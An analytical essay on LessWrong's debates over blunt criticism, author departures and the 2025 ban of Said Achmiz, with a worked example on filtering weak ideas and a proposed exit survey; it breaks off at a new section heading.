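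Another commenter, who had read some of the original sources, thought the Society's manners had helped its experiments. Gentlemen of the time might fight a duel if someone doubted their honesty, so the Society made it normal to repeat a colleague's experiment and report a different result without calling him a liar. That supports Vaniver's belief that good manners can help people find errors, but it also supports Davis, because these manners made it easier to check other people's work.

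Davis said he didn't think the cost of upsetting people was literally zero. He wanted a culture that trains people to take criticism better, and he thought talk of prices gave them an excuse not to try. Vaniver agreed that this ability is valuable but objected that Davis wanted to require it of everyone without working out how people acquire it. He also didn't believe that Achmiz's comments had, on balance, taught it to anyone.

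## Deciding whether blunt criticism filters out weak ideas

Vaniver and Davis disagreed about how much weight to give the downsides of blunt criticism. Defenders of Said Achmiz usually claim that comments like his stop bad ideas before other people build on them, not that his comments are pleasant.

### The argument for filtering

The argument has four steps:

1. It takes much less work to check an idea than to produce one, so a few critics can examine far more ideas than they could write up themselves.
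2. A sound idea survives a request for a definition or an example, and an empty one doesn't.
3. Authors who want to be right gain whenever a critic finds a mistake, so criticism mostly drives away people who don't care whether they are right.
4. LessWrong exists to help people reach true beliefs, so its users should put up with some unpleasantness for that purpose.

In *Critic Contributions Are Logically Irrelevant* (2025), Zack M. Davis uses one of his own mistakes to show how little effort it can take to check a claim. In an earlier post he had implied that mathematicians can measure the size of any continuous function by the largest value it reaches, ignoring minus signs. This fails for a function like x², which grows without limit. A commenter pointed out the error, and everyone who read the comment avoided it.

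Davis concludes that a critical comment's value depends on its text. A comment is useful if it alerts readers to a real flaw and harmful if the flaw doesn't exist. He thinks it would be worth just as much if a language model had written it, or if a random character generator had produced it by chance. He was answering Oliver Habryka and Duncan Sabien, who had complained about harsh critics who build little themselves. Habryka had compared one such critic to a coach who doesn't play the sport but berates the team whenever anyone moves.

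One reader objected that people can accept a correction at once if it comes from someone known to be good at mathematics, but if it comes from a stranger, they have to work through it themselves or wait for someone else to. Davis accepts that readers who can't judge a comment can reasonably consider who wrote it. But he doesn't think knowing that a commenter also writes posts tells them much, since both are just writing.

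In 2023, Achmiz defended requests for examples by imagining how different authors would react to the one-word comment "Examples?" An author who presented her idea as a guess can say that she has none yet and ask readers for some. An author who made a confident claim and left out the examples to save space can supply them. Only an author who made a confident claim without support has reason to feel insulted, and Achmiz thinks that is the author's own fault. He also thinks it is a mistake to compare a short question with a complete critique, because the question is one part of a joint effort, like a piston in a car, and other commenters can add the rest.

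Achmiz was answering a user who had compared such questions to looking for loose change on the pavement. This user thought the questions had some value, but too little to make up for the frustration they cause. The user wanted critics to explain how an ambiguous word could mislead readers, or to check the author's evidence.

*Comment on "Banning Said Achmiz"* is Davis's fullest defence of the idea that honest authors gain from criticism. He argues that a forum can force people to get their arguments in order only if commenters point out whatever is wrong, including small things. He asks why an author would include a point too minor to want corrected. He also expects banning Achmiz to attract people who don't care whether what they say is true, because those who do care want others to question them.

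That last claim is the weakest part of the argument. Many people want to be right but have little spare time, or dislike being sneered at. Benjamin Hoffman, the author in the yeast dispute, eventually accepted Achmiz's objection to his examples, but he had still left the original discussion.

### Whether the effort ratio matters

Habryka doesn't think easy checking is always an advantage. He guesses that a critical comment takes five times as long to answer as to write, which would let a hostile critic overwhelm almost any author. He also argues in *Banning Said Achmiz (and broader thoughts on moderation)* that the critic has little to lose, because a good answer lets the critic take credit for drawing out a useful explanation, and a bad answer means the critic has exposed a bad idea. Critics can also stop replying whenever they like, while readers expect the author to continue.

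Davis replies under the heading "Effort Ratios Are Logically Irrelevant". He agrees that asking a question is usually easier than answering it, because checking is often easier than producing. But he thinks this would be a problem only if each unanswered question took a point from the author and gave it to the critic. He doesn't think readers keep score that way, since nobody considers a famous author worse than an unknown one because the famous author attracts more critics. He says answers already earn more credit than questions, so "the market clears", and the only reason to suppress probing questions is to keep people from noticing flaws.

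But the effort ratio matters even if nobody is tracking it. Criticism works as a filter only if sound posts look better than flawed ones afterward. Suppose a sound post and a flawed post each attract four questions. The first author answers all four and the second answers one, so readers can tell the posts apart. If each post attracts 40 questions and both authors have time for only four, readers see 36 unanswered questions under the first post and 39 under the second. The extra questions make the posts harder to tell apart, even if every question is reasonable.

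Davis would answer that readers can downvote the pointless questions and other people can answer some of the good ones. He says this works to the extent that the community can tell good criticism from bad, and that if it can't, it has bigger problems.

Habryka thinks blunt criticism often can't filter out weak ideas. Replying to Davis in 2025, he wrote that a critique is nearly always a request for a long exchange, except in the most technical fields, where people can easily check individual claims. He considers critiques easy to produce, often wrong and hard to assess. He thinks original work is hard to produce, but that good work is fairly easy to recognize where people can measure how well it performs. He therefore takes someone's good original work as strong evidence that they are worth arguing with, and a record of mixed criticism as weak evidence.

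Some users were unconvinced. One asked why people couldn't judge critics by their other critiques, and thought most critics would be happy if authors quickly admitted the mistake. This user said threads get long because authors usually disagree with the criticism. Someone in the same discussion said that just as many people would have complained about Achmiz if he had written two of the site's best posts and commented in exactly the same way. This is probably true, and it suggests that authors mind how he comments much more than how few posts he writes.

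Another commenter estimated that people typically put 10 to 100 times as much effort into a post as into a comment. If so, a forum will find a lost author's work much harder to replace than a lost critic's.

### One Socrates or many

Sabien agrees that a forum needs critics. In *Killing Socrates* (2023), he writes that a community without a Socrates ends up with an emperor walking naked through the streets, and that one Socrates can prevent this. But he worries about what happens when many people copy Socrates, who in his account wins arguments by always attacking and never defending anything. This Socrates asks people to define ordinary words, and if they say that only a fool would need a definition, he cheerfully agrees that he is a fool and asks again. Each question makes it a little harder to contribute.

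If enough people criticize bluntly, the most sensitive authors leave. Critics then make up a larger share of the forum, which makes it less rewarding for the next most sensitive authors, who leave too. Sabien finds it plausible that the Athenians, after a military defeat and several coups, responded proportionately when they executed Socrates.

He took the idea from Vaniver, who had once thought that one of LessWrong's big problems was an imbalance between producing ideas and selecting among them. There was little new writing, and some commenters wanted to treat authors more harshly so that they would write better. When Vaniver asked authors what would get them to write more, they said harsh comments were a big reason they didn't. Ben Pace had a similar concern when he warned Achmiz in 2018.

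The trial of Socrates is poor evidence about a web forum, and Sabien doesn't say how many critics are too many. One commenter guessed that the best ratio of criticism to construction might be about one to ten. But the first critic could be much more useful than the fifth. If 80 posts have flaws and each critic spots half of the flawed posts that earlier critics missed, the first critic catches 40, the second 20, the third 10, the fourth 5 and the fifth two or three. Authors may have to spend about as long answering the fifth critic as the first. The numbers would fall more slowly if the critics knew about different subjects and looked for different kinds of mistake.

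Sabien also complains that people treat half-baked ideas as if they were poison. He contrasts spending 3,300 words on the flaws in one part of somebody's work with spending them on a better replacement. A commenter who had been writing less for LessWrong partly disagreed, saying they would much rather get a 3,300-word rebuttal than a 15-word question that leaves the author to do all the work. A long rebuttal takes the critic some effort and shows the author exactly what to answer.

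### Early or late

Habryka thought Achmiz's kind of criticism would suit LessWrong's annual review, in which users reassess older posts with hindsight. Achmiz had barely taken part in it. He said he had limited time and found it overwhelming to consider so many posts at once, but he also had a principled objection.

In *Formative vs. summative evaluations*, Achmiz applies a distinction from software design to ideas. Designers do formative evaluations early, even on paper prototypes, when a bad design is still easy to throw out. They do summative evaluations on a nearly finished product, when they can fix small problems but nobody wants to start again. He thinks readers should likewise ask what a word means as soon as a post appears, before the idea becomes an assumption in a dozen other posts.

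When an anonymous user reposted Sabien's *Killing Socrates* on the EA Forum, one commenter defended pruning false statements later, because rough approximations can help people see the general shape of something true. For example, an author might begin with "adults are smarter than kids" on the way to some other point, and a reader might reply that some children are smarter than many adults. The reader is right, but the author loses their train of thought. After this has happened often enough, the author starts to expect it, closes the draft and does something else.

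The two sides have different kinds of comment in mind. A question about a central term is most useful on the first day, because the author can fix the problem with one sentence and later readers will understand the post. Pointing out an exception to a rough generalization can usually wait until the author has shown whether the argument depends on it.

### An invented example

How much harsh criticism is worthwhile depends on how many weak ideas it catches and which authors it drives away.

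Suppose 100 authors have each drafted one post, and 20 of the posts are sound and 80 are flawed. The prospect of mild criticism drives off 5% of authors before they publish, and the criticism exposes half of the flawed posts that are published. Harsh criticism drives off 25% of authors and exposes 80% of the published flawed posts. Assume at first that authors with sound drafts are as likely to leave as authors with flawed ones.

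With mild criticism, authors publish 19 sound posts and 76 flawed ones, of which critics expose 38. Of the 57 unexposed posts, 19 (33%) are sound. With harsh criticism, authors publish 15 sound posts and 60 flawed ones, of which critics expose 48. Of the 27 unexposed posts, 15 (56%) are sound. Readers lose four sound posts under harsh criticism, but they can trust the unexposed posts much more.

The result changes if harsh criticism still drives off 25 authors but they aren't a random selection:

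| Kind of criticism and who leaves | Sound posts | Flawed posts nobody exposes | Sound share of unexposed posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 19 | 38 | 33% |
| Harsh, only authors of flawed posts leave | 20 | 11 | 65% |
| Harsh, authors leave evenly | 15 | 12 | 56% |
| Harsh, 10 of the 20 sound authors leave | 10 | 13 | 43% |
| Harsh, 15 of the 20 sound authors leave | 5 | 14 | 26% |

If Davis is right that people who care about the truth welcome criticism, harsh criticism gives the forum more sound posts and fewer undetected flaws. If careful authors are the first to leave, the forum ends up with very little worth reading. But harsh criticism leaves readers with a less reliable set of posts only if at least 14 of the 25 people who leave are sound authors. If fewer than 14 are, the choice is between more good ideas and fewer bad ones. The best available evidence about who leaves LessWrong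 is people's own stated reasons for leaving.

Whether harsh criticism is worthwhile depends on how much harm an undetected flawed post does compared with the good a sound one does. When authors leave evenly, harsh criticism removes four sound posts and 26 undetected flawed ones, so it is worthwhile if a flawed post does more than about 15% (4 divided by 26) as much harm as a sound post does good. If half the sound authors leave, the threshold rises to 36%. If 15 of them leave, it is 58%.

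The example favors harsh critics because it assumes they never discredit a sound post. If authors leave at the same rate whether their posts are sound or weak, but harsh critics wrongly discredit one in five of the sound posts, only 12 sound posts remain, and the share of surviving posts that are sound falls from 56% to 50%.

The example also assumes that critics have to be harsh to catch more flaws. A critic could have explained what was wrong with Hoffman's examples more fully and less insultingly than Achmiz did, and Hoffman might have stayed in the argument. But courteous criticism takes longer to write, so there may be less of it. One LessWrong user predicted that if the site discouraged low-effort criticism, it would simply get less criticism. Another replied that they would comment more if the comment sections were less unpleasant.

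### Facts and purposes

Most of the argument for filtering concerns facts that people could check. They could measure how long it takes to write and answer comments, test whether readers can tell good criticism from bad, and compare the work of authors who left with the work of those who stayed. Experiments on how criticism affects the production of ideas are also relevant.

In the last part of *Critic Contributions Are Logically Irrelevant*, Davis admits that his conclusion depends on what LessWrong is for. He imagines a website whose administrators want to maximize advertising revenue and whose contributors write for status. If harsh comments drive contributors away, those administrators might reasonably disapprove of critics who never write posts. But he says that anyone who disapproves of such critics must care about something other than correctness.

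A commenter objected that almost everybody on LessWrong cares about correctness, but almost nobody cares only about correctness. Davis's heading for this part referred to people who don't care about maximizing correctness, which sounds like an accusation. He briefly mentioned another possible goal that most users would share, the total number of interesting ideas on the site, but used advertising revenue as his example because he thought it was easier to measure and should be a good proxy. The commenter pointed out that most of the site's readers would find the advertising example distasteful.

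The commenter is right, and Davis's position has another problem. Even people who care only about the truth have reason to worry about losing authors. A forum with no posts would contain no mistakes, but Davis obviously doesn't want that, because he wants readers to end up with accurate beliefs and somebody has to supply those.

A commenter on *Speaking of Stag Hunts*, a LessWrong post about what kind of community the site should be, argued that when there are millions of directions to go in, it isn't hard to find one that leads slightly uphill, but it is much harder to find the best one. Critics who catch every wrong step would still leave most of the work of finding the best direction undone.

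### What alignment changes

Some claims in alignment research are easy to check, and others are almost impossible to check. Habryka named computer security as a field where a group of people who mostly criticize can work well. Someone there who thinks a system has a hole can prove it by breaking in. Parts of alignment are similar. If the doctoral student says that her test catches deceptive models, a critic can train a deceptive model to pass it. A blunt comment reporting that result would be one of the most useful she could get, whoever wrote it.

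Other alignment claims concern systems far more capable than any that exist. Nobody can test these claims by experiment, and a critic can always ask for one more definition or example. Readers can then infer little from unanswered questions about whether a claim is true, because an author with a sound idea may have as little evidence to offer as a confused one.

A dispute over *AI 2027*, a detailed story of how powerful AI might arrive, shows how hard it is to divide the work between writers and critics. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its writers, had challenged a critic to write a competing scenario, which a commenter under Davis's post thought was far too much to ask. Another critic, titotal, had argued that the writers had too much freedom in choosing which curve to fit to their data, and nobody needs to predict the whole future to make that point. A supporter of Kokotajlo compared the situation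 to a shared room that one person finally redecorates after years of neglect, and said the people who never helped shouldn't just stand around complaining. Someone else replied that a housemate who is allergic to the new plants is entitled to say so without repainting the room.

The commenter was right that a specific error in a forecast is worth reporting even if the critic offers no alternative. But a general complaint that a forecast is too speculative helps much less, since any forecast of the next decade will be speculative. It is reasonable to ask a critic who makes that complaint for an alternative.

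Mistakes also do more harm in alignment if people act on them. If a laboratory relied on the student's test and it didn't work, the harm could far exceed the good done by a typical sound post. In the invented example, that would favour harsh criticism even if many good authors left. But a field with few good ideas can also lose a great deal when one careful researcher stops publishing, so higher stakes don't settle the question unless someone knows which loss is more likely.

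Short questions may also miss the errors that spread furthest. One user who reviewed popular LessWrong posts found that some of the most memorable evidence for key ideas was much weaker than it had first seemed. For instance, a post about light stimulation quoted a claim that a hat fitted with LEDs greatly improved productivity, but the research behind the claim had used a high-grade medical laser at a precise wavelength and found limited, inconsistent benefits. The hat would have been a ready answer to "Examples?" To find the problem, someone had to look up the original study, which takes time and effort.

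One user proposed letting authors mark a post as half-baked, so that critics would have to put substantial effort into improving it, or as fully baked and open to any criticism. The same user suspected that Sabien wouldn't like this, because he wanted his posts to count as half-baked when people criticized them and fully baked when people gave credit. Sabien objected to the accusation. The proposal would still work well for alignment research. The student could label her first sketch half-baked and get help with it. If she later wanted a laboratory to use her test, she would have to change the label, and readers would know they could criticize it freely.

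## Finding out who stopped posting and why

In the invented example, the value of harsh criticism depended on which authors it drove away. On the real site, a few people have publicly said that they were leaving or posting less, and why. More often, moderators have summarized what authors told them privately, or users have noticed that someone stopped posting and guessed the reason.

A person's public statement is the best evidence because anyone can read it in full, though people may give a polite reason instead of the real one. A moderator's summary depends on the moderator's memory and on what they expected to hear. Someone's absence shows that they stopped posting but is almost no evidence of why.

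### What researchers said in 2019

In 2019 Wei Dai attended a retreat with many AI alignment researchers and found that the vast majority didn't post or comment on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum, or did so much less than he would have liked. He had no chance to ask them why, so *Disincentives for participating on LW/AF* (2019) lists his guesses: criticism that feels too harsh, downvotes, a lack of upvotes or replies, the effort of writing, the wait for an answer, and the feeling of losing a debate when the other person gets more upvotes. He later added the fear of leaving a public record of being wrong.

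Dai said he was speculating from his own experience and suggested that the LessWrong team run a survey. He also noted that people differ in how much unpleasantness they can stand, so a forum unpleasant enough to keep out weak work by thick-skinned people will also keep out some good work by sensitive ones. He proposed removing downvotes from the Alignment Forum and letting two people publish a live conversation as one post, with the votes going equally to both. LessWrong later added a feature much like the second proposal, called dialogues. In 2025 a team member said it hadn't succeeded amazingly well, because dialogues were hard to read and hard for two authors to coordinate.

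Several researchers replied with their own reasons. Rohin Shah's main reason was that most people on the two sites shared a set of assumptions about AI safety that he didn't. He called it "viewpoint X" because he couldn't define it precisely. People who held it tended to focus on extremely intelligent systems and on utility functions (formulas that score how much an agent wants each outcome). They also wanted exact solutions, while he preferred methods that still work when something goes slightly wrong.

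He saw the imbalance in the posts, the votes and the replies. He thought all of the last 20 or so posts on the Alignment Forum, excluding newsletters and one retrospective, came from viewpoint X. In his own series on how AI might learn human values, the third chapter contained the view he wanted to get across, but it got fewer upvotes than most of the first two, which he had written to prepare readers for it.

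Shah expected that a critical comment from someone with viewpoint X would probably not be useful to him, but that he would "feel obligated to reply anyway". He didn't complain of rudeness, and felt this pressure even when he imagined a perfectly courteous critic. Dai advised him not to feel obliged, and Shah said this seemed right but was hard for him in practice. Habryka similarly says that authors can't comfortably ignore Said Achmiz's questions.

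Shah and a researcher who posts as TurnTrout once moved a disagreement from the comments to private messages. Shah estimated that they understood each other about five times faster, mainly because the replies came immediately. He also didn't have to justify statements that TurnTrout already accepted. But he thought the private conversation was no use to newcomers, so he wrote a summary afterwards.

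The other replies gave a range of reasons, and politer comments would remove few of them:

| Reason for taking little part | Would politer comments help? |
|---|---|
| Talking in person achieves more per minute than writing comments. | No |
| Quick comments contain errors, and readers think less of people who make them. | A little, if readers forgave mistakes |
| Readers compare every post with the best work of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Scott Alexander, so an informal research note takes too long to write. | A little |
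| Votes pull a researcher's taste towards the average taste on LessWrong. | No |
| Special badges and karma for Alignment Forum members create two classes of user. | No |
| Critics raise something the author isn't interested in, and the author has to answer in case bystanders think there is no answer. | Only if critics also kept to the subject |

On the last point, one participant said it helped when a critic began by admitting that the comment wasn't about the main point.

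These replies are good evidence that researchers stay away for reasons other than harshness, but poor evidence about how much harshness matters. Everyone who answered was still willing to comment on the site, and a researcher frightened by the comments would be among the least likely to say so there.

### Hadfield-Menell and the work that people misread

Dylan Hadfield-Menell, an academic AI safety researcher, explained his reasons on Twitter, where he criticized LessWrong five days in a row and Habryka argued with him.

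Hadfield-Menell began with a story about an economist who published a paper on alignment and then posted about it on LessWrong. The paper derived a result from certain assumptions. According to Hadfield-Menell, commenters kept telling the economist that the assumptions were false, and nobody discussed the theory itself. The economist asked him what the point of posting there was and, as far as Hadfield-Menell knows, never worked on alignment again. Habryka guessed that the story was largely misrepresentative, because he thinks LessWrong is unusually good at separating "if X, then Y" from the claim that X is true. Hadfield-Menell wouldn't identify the economist, so nobody else can check the story, and it is weak evidence.

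Hadfield-Menell then discussed his own work on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a mathematical model in which a robot tries to do what a person wants without knowing at the start what that is. He meant it as a precise language for describing a class of alignment problems that people could probably solve. He says people from LessWrong treated it as a proposed solution to the whole problem, argued against that, and never seriously tried to find out what it was for. He has kept his distance from the site ever since.

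Habryka replied that LessWrong had more than 100 posts and at least 500 comments on CIRL. He had read the paper more than five times and spent over 50 hours on the subject. If anything, he wished the site had paid it less attention. He blamed the misunderstanding mostly on Stuart Russell, Hadfield-Menell's better-known co-author, who he said had been telling people that CIRL solved large parts of the problem. Hadfield-Menell answered that he wasn't Russell, and that academics judge a paper by what is in it.

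Another researcher, Lawrence Chan, partly supported Hadfield-Menell. He said Hadfield-Menell had explained the intended meaning to him several times, starting in about 2017, and he regretted never writing it up. Chan thought Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute shared the blame because it had treated the papers uncharitably. Shah had also needed to state in his series on human values that CIRL wasn't a blueprint for a safe AI, which Chan took as a sign that the mistake was widespread.

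But Hadfield-Menell had never made his case on LessWrong. He said he had explained it in person to a lot of people from the site, and had seen how exhausting it was for outsiders to argue there. Habryka found this a strange complaint to make about a website. He thought it reasonable to guess from conversations elsewhere how LessWrong would treat you, but he knew the comment sections well and believed people there would have engaged in depth and quickly changed their minds.

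Habryka may be right about what would have happened, but the number of comments shows only that people were interested. An author may find 500 comments about a claim he didn't make more discouraging than none. Anyone who wants to know why researchers stay away also has to consider the impressions they form at workshops and in private conversations, because the comment sections Habryka moderates don't show when a bad conversation led someone not to post.

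Hadfield-Menell said he expected that at least four out of five professionally trained researchers who tried to engage with LessWrong had a similar experience, but he gave no count to support this impression. His complaint resembles Shah's, but both men had worked at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, Russell's research group at Berkeley, so their accounts aren't independent. Hadfield-Menell called the arguments adversarial, but he mainly objected that people were attacking something he hadn't said, so a rule against sneering wouldn't have helped him much.

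### People whom criticism did put off

Some people say that unpleasant comments made them post less. In a 2023 open thread about how users felt about LessWrong, one writer said they used to post strange ideas there immediately but had stopped because they expected the reception to be dispiriting. Over the years they had received fewer comments that built on an idea and more that amounted to "we don't want you to say that". They weren't sure whether the site or their own writing had changed, and they were also drawn to YouTube, where the possible audience was much larger.

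Another person in the thread slightly dreaded logging on and complained of groupthink. Others wanted the site to be stricter. One had given up on the EA Forum because newcomers had lowered its standards, and was now quicker to abandon conversations on LessWrong for the same reason. Another thought people undervalued the site's civility and rigour. Several had hidden posts about AI because there were so many. No change to the commenting rules would please all of these people, and a change that brought back the writer with strange ideas might drive away the person who wanted higher standards.

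The anonymous user who reposted Duncan Sabien's *Killing Socrates* on the EA Forum had more than 2,500 karma there and had been a member for over seven years. They had more or less stopped posting on both forums, for exactly the reasons Sabien gives. They thought that for every well-known person who leaves over the comments, tens or even more than 100 others leave silently. The user's account of why they stopped posting is good evidence about one person, but their estimate of how many others leave is a guess, and they didn't explain how they arrived at it.

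Another EA Forum user said that their urge to say something usually outweighed their anxiety about posting only on emotional subjects such as scandals. If that is common, a forum with an intimidating comment section will lose calm, useful posts and keep the angry ones. A third user wanted authors to be able to switch comments off. Someone who often commented on scandals reported that several central figures in the effective altruism movement hated posting on the forum and were afraid of what people would say. That report is second-hand, but the commenter had reason to play it down because they regretted some of their own comments about those figures.

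After Habryka banned Achmiz in 2025, a former LessWrong reader gave an unusually exact account of why they had left years earlier. They had found the ideas fascinating and commented very occasionally before drifting away. They remembered being afraid of Achmiz, but said the main reason they left was the effort of learning all the concepts, and put Achmiz's share of the decision at about one-eighth. They said they were now more likely to try again. A member of Sabien's circle had encouraged them to post this, and had also offered five dollars to anyone who opposed the ban and would say so in the comments.

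The ban itself drove away at least one user, who had defended Achmiz and announced that they were deactivating their account in protest. Several people asked them to stay, including one who supported the ban and thought this user's criticism had none of Achmiz's faults. Alicorn, a member for 16 years with about 30,000 karma, was also dismayed by the ban and said that if she did wander back to the site out of habit, it would leave a bad taste in her mouth.

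### Guessing from silence

In mid-2025 the user sunwillrise listed 11 well-known writers who had left LessWrong or now posted much less there, including Yudkowsky, Alexander, Sabien, Dai, TurnTrout and Gwern. The list appeared in *sunwillrise's Shortform*, a running thread begun in 2024. sunwillrise thought Achmiz was right about most of the issues he raised, but suspected that Achmiz had contributed, at least a little, to the site losing something these writers used to provide.

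One of the 11, lsusr, had said goodbye to the site as an April Fools' joke, so sunwillrise corrected the entry. Gwern replied that Achmiz wasn't his reason. The two rarely argued on LessWrong because they did all their arguing in a chat room. Gwern joked that Achmiz was probably responsible indirectly, by making Gwern's website so good that Gwern would rather write there.

Gwern gave several other reasons. He had more to write than he used to and got less out of arguing. He thought the old LessWrong would probably have loved his 11 or so pages on cat psychology, but saw little point in submitting them to a site that now mostly discussed AI. Writers with their own sites also build up an audience, and Gwern estimated that Alexander earns several thousand dollars a post. He said that being able to ban one particular user of the old site from his posts would have made only a slight difference.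 He would be suspicious of anyone who still wrote as much on LessWrong in 2025 as in 2015, and thought people should instead ask where the next generation of writers was.

Ben Pace suggested that any explanation has to do better than the simplest one, that most people don't keep blogging for ten years. On that view, even a forum with delightful comments would have lost most of the 11 by now. sunwillrise accepted this but thought the site had also failed to train new writers to replace them.

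Dai is an odd inclusion on a list of people Achmiz may have pushed away, since Dai said he would miss him. Among the others who have spoken, Gwern and Alexander don't blame Achmiz, but Sabien does. Guesses based on silence were wrong often enough in this small group that similar guesses about people who haven't spoken shouldn't count for much.

### The disputed list of discouraged authors

In a footnote to *Banning Said Achmiz (and broader thoughts on moderation)*, Habryka wrote that many top authors had named Achmiz as a top reason for not wanting to post or comment on LessWrong. When Achmiz asked before the ban who these authors were, Habryka guessed that they made up more than half of the people who had written more than ten posts that Achmiz commented on. He named Yudkowsky, Alexander, Jacob Falkovich, Elizabeth van Nostrand and himself, and mentioned dozens of others.

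Davis replied that two of those names were wrong. After the ban, Sting (2025) asked for evidence in *Which top authors did Said Achmiz drive away?* Sting didn't think the comments Habryka had quoted deserved a ban, but thought that driving away many top authors would justify one. The table covers seven of the authors whose views came up in these arguments.

| Author | Public evidence | What it supports |
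|---|---|---|
| Duncan Sabien | He told Achmiz that one essay was "not on LessWrong because of you, specifically". | Achmiz kept at least one essay off the site. |
| DirectedEvolution | He had told the moderators that Achmiz was one of three people who came to mind as making the site worse for him. | He disliked Achmiz's presence, but didn't say here that he posted less. |
| Lukas Gloor | He called Achmiz's way of asking questions one of the most off-putting things about LessWrong. | He disliked the comments, though less so later. |
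| Matt Goldenberg | He found Achmiz's comments unpleasant, according to Sting. | He disliked the comments. |
| Elizabeth van Nostrand | Habryka had no public quotation to hand, but was sure she would confirm something close to his claim. | Habryka believes she agrees with him. |
| Scott Alexander | Asked about Achmiz, he said he had no direct opinion and couldn't remember any personal experience of him. | Habryka was wrong to name him, or Alexander has forgotten. |
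| Jacob Falkovich | Sting describes his view of Achmiz as positive. | Habryka was probably wrong to name him. |

Sabien is the only author here who says that Achmiz stopped him from publishing something on LessWrong. He chose another site for the essay because, at the time, he had no way to keep Achmiz out of the discussion on LessWrong. Being able to ban Achmiz from his own posts would apparently have been enough for him to publish it there. Sting left Sabien out of the count because Habryka had said that Sabien's quarrel with Achmiz played no substantial role in the decision to ban Achmiz from the site. Sabien's case therefore can't justify that decision by itself, but he still belongs on a list of authors whom Achmiz discouraged.

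In May 2024, about a year after his complaint, Gloor added a note saying that he had liked a couple of Achmiz's recent comments and couldn't remember any that showed the old pattern. Habryka pointed out that he too thought Achmiz was behaving better around that time, before his behavior got worse again.

The evidence about Van Nostrand comes mainly from Habryka. He also quoted a deletion notice, apparently hers, which called the deleted comment a reasonable question from someone whose reasonable questions lead to costly, unproductive discussions. She was deleting it because she didn't want to argue with that person in particular. Achmiz said her opinion should be disregarded because she was or had been a moderator. That is too strict, because a moderator can also be an author, and someone who has read many complaints about a user may still have her own reasons for avoiding him. But moderators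 talk to one another, so her view and Habryka's aren't independent.

Alexander did say he had heard that Achmiz was very confrontational, and agreed that this could make a website less pleasant. Habryka says he remembers private comments to this effect from both Alexander and Falkovich. Alexander may once have agreed in general terms that harsh commenters were a problem, and Habryka may have remembered this as a complaint about Achmiz. Nobody can now establish what Alexander said in private, and his public answer should count for more than Habryka's memory.

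Yudkowsky's case is less clear. In 2018 he insisted on being able to delete comments, which fits a general wish to control his comment sections, and Habryka doesn't give Achmiz as a reason when he describes this in *[Meta] New moderation tools and moderation guidelines*.

Sting also found two authors with mixed experiences. philh, who has about 7,800 karma, considered Achmiz frequently very annoying but occasionally valuable for pointing out things few others would. He had banned Achmiz from his personal blog posts but not his frontpage posts. Gordon Worley, whose ban on Achmiz had set off the 2025 argument, reported some positive exchanges with Achmiz in the weeks before the site ban and had considered lifting his own ban if they continued. Neither said that Achmiz had driven him from the site.

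Achmiz denied that there were any confirmed examples until Habryka produced Sabien's statement about the essay, and then said there was one. He compared Habryka to someone who claims to have seen white ravens but keeps pointing at black ones. After a few such mistakes, he argued, listeners should doubt that person's ability to recognize a white raven, not just the birds already shown.

This is a good argument against Habryka's summaries of private conversations, where readers have to rely on his judgement of what someone meant. It doesn't affect the public quotations, which readers can judge for themselves. Achmiz also set a demanding standard, since Gloor and DirectedEvolution plainly found Achmiz's comments a serious drawback of the site, even if neither announced that he was leaving.

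The two men also argued about who counts as a top author. Habryka excluded Worley, who had written over 2,700 comments and had about 10,000 karma, but included Gloor, who had written 700 and had about 4,000. When Achmiz asked for a definition, Habryka said he meant roughly the 50 or 100 active authors who in his view contributed most to the site. Another user thought most readers would understand the phrase that way. They may, but under this definition Habryka could decide after the fact whether a complaint came from a top author. Anyone can apply Sting's threshold of 5,000 karma, though it is crude and would leave out Gloor.

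Habryka's best evidence is a summary Arnold wrote in 2023. Arnold could recall seven complaints about Achmiz from users with more than 2,000 karma who weren't on the team. One user said they had left LessWrong a few years earlier because of him. Three or four others described him as a central example of a pattern that made them participate less or kept them from having certain important conversations there. At least four members of the team had complained as users, and Arnold thought at least five less established users had complained about him by name.

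Arnold distinguished people who left from those who posted less or only complained, while Habryka's claims tend to combine these groups. By Arnold's count, Achmiz drove away one established user and discouraged three or four more. If Arnold remembered correctly, that is a real loss for a site with a limited number of good writers, but it is much less than half of the writers whose posts Achmiz often commented on. Everyone Arnold mentioned adds up to about 16 people, which falls short of dozens. The true number could be higher, since Arnold was working from memory and some people never complain to anyone, but moderators can't use unheard complaints as evidence for a particular figure.

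Habryka says he didn't need these complaints to decide on the ban. Achmiz answered that Habryka had listed the claim about top authors among his reasons for spending so much time on one commenter. Habryka called it half a sentence in a footnote to a 15,000-word post. Many readers cared about the claim, however small its part in the decision. Sting, who had read the whole post, concluded that this claim would decide whether the ban was right.

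### What an exit survey would need

When Achmiz challenged him, Habryka relied on quotations, Arnold's summary and the site's public list of author bans. A survey like the one Dai had suggested six years earlier would have given him better evidence. Habryka and Achmiz also argued about authors who were easy to think of because they were famous or had complained.

The survey's organizers would have to decide whom to ask before looking at any names. They could contact everyone who published at least five posts in one year and none in the next, along with an equal number of similar authors who kept posting. Without the second group, they might find that half of those who stopped disliked the comments, but miss that half of those who continued did too. They would also need to ask some alignment researchers who have never posted on LessWrong, such as the people Dai met at the retreat.

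Somebody outside the LessWrong team should ask the questions and keep respondents' names private. One person in the 2023 thread worried that criticizing the site would damage their standing with the moderators, and another said they tended not to give negative feedback unless someone explicitly asked for it. An author may also tell Habryka what he seems to want to hear, or tell a friend of Achmiz the opposite.

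The wording of the survey questions also affects the answers. Suppose the doctoral student stops posting. Her thesis is due, her last essay got only two comments, and one of them was curt. She will say yes if the survey asks whether harsh comments discouraged her, but she may mention only the thesis if it asks why she stopped. The survey should therefore first ask for her reasons in her own words, then show her a list and ask how much each reason contributed, much as the former reader gave Achmiz one-eighth of the blame. She should also be able to link to a discussion that put her off, so that somebody can check whether the problem was an insult, a misreading or a correct objection she disliked.

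Many people wouldn't answer the survey. Suppose 200 authors stopped posting, 80 reply, and 20 of those say that harsh comments were a major reason. That is 25% of the replies, but the share among all 200 could be anywhere from 10%, if none of the other 120 left for that reason, to 70%, if they all did. To narrow this range, the survey team could choose 30 of the 120 at random and try much harder to reach them, by telephone or through friends. If all 30 answered and three said harsh comments were a major reason, the best estimate would be 12 of the 120, and 32 of all 200 authors, or 16%.

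## Measuring whether the rules work

An exit survey can show why people believe they stopped posting, but not whether they would have stayed under different rules. To learn that, researchers have to compare people who were subject to a rule with similar people who weren't. They have done this on Reddit, Wikipedia and the comment pages of news sites, which are all far larger than LessWrong and mostly have simpler rules.

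### Posting the rules above a discussion

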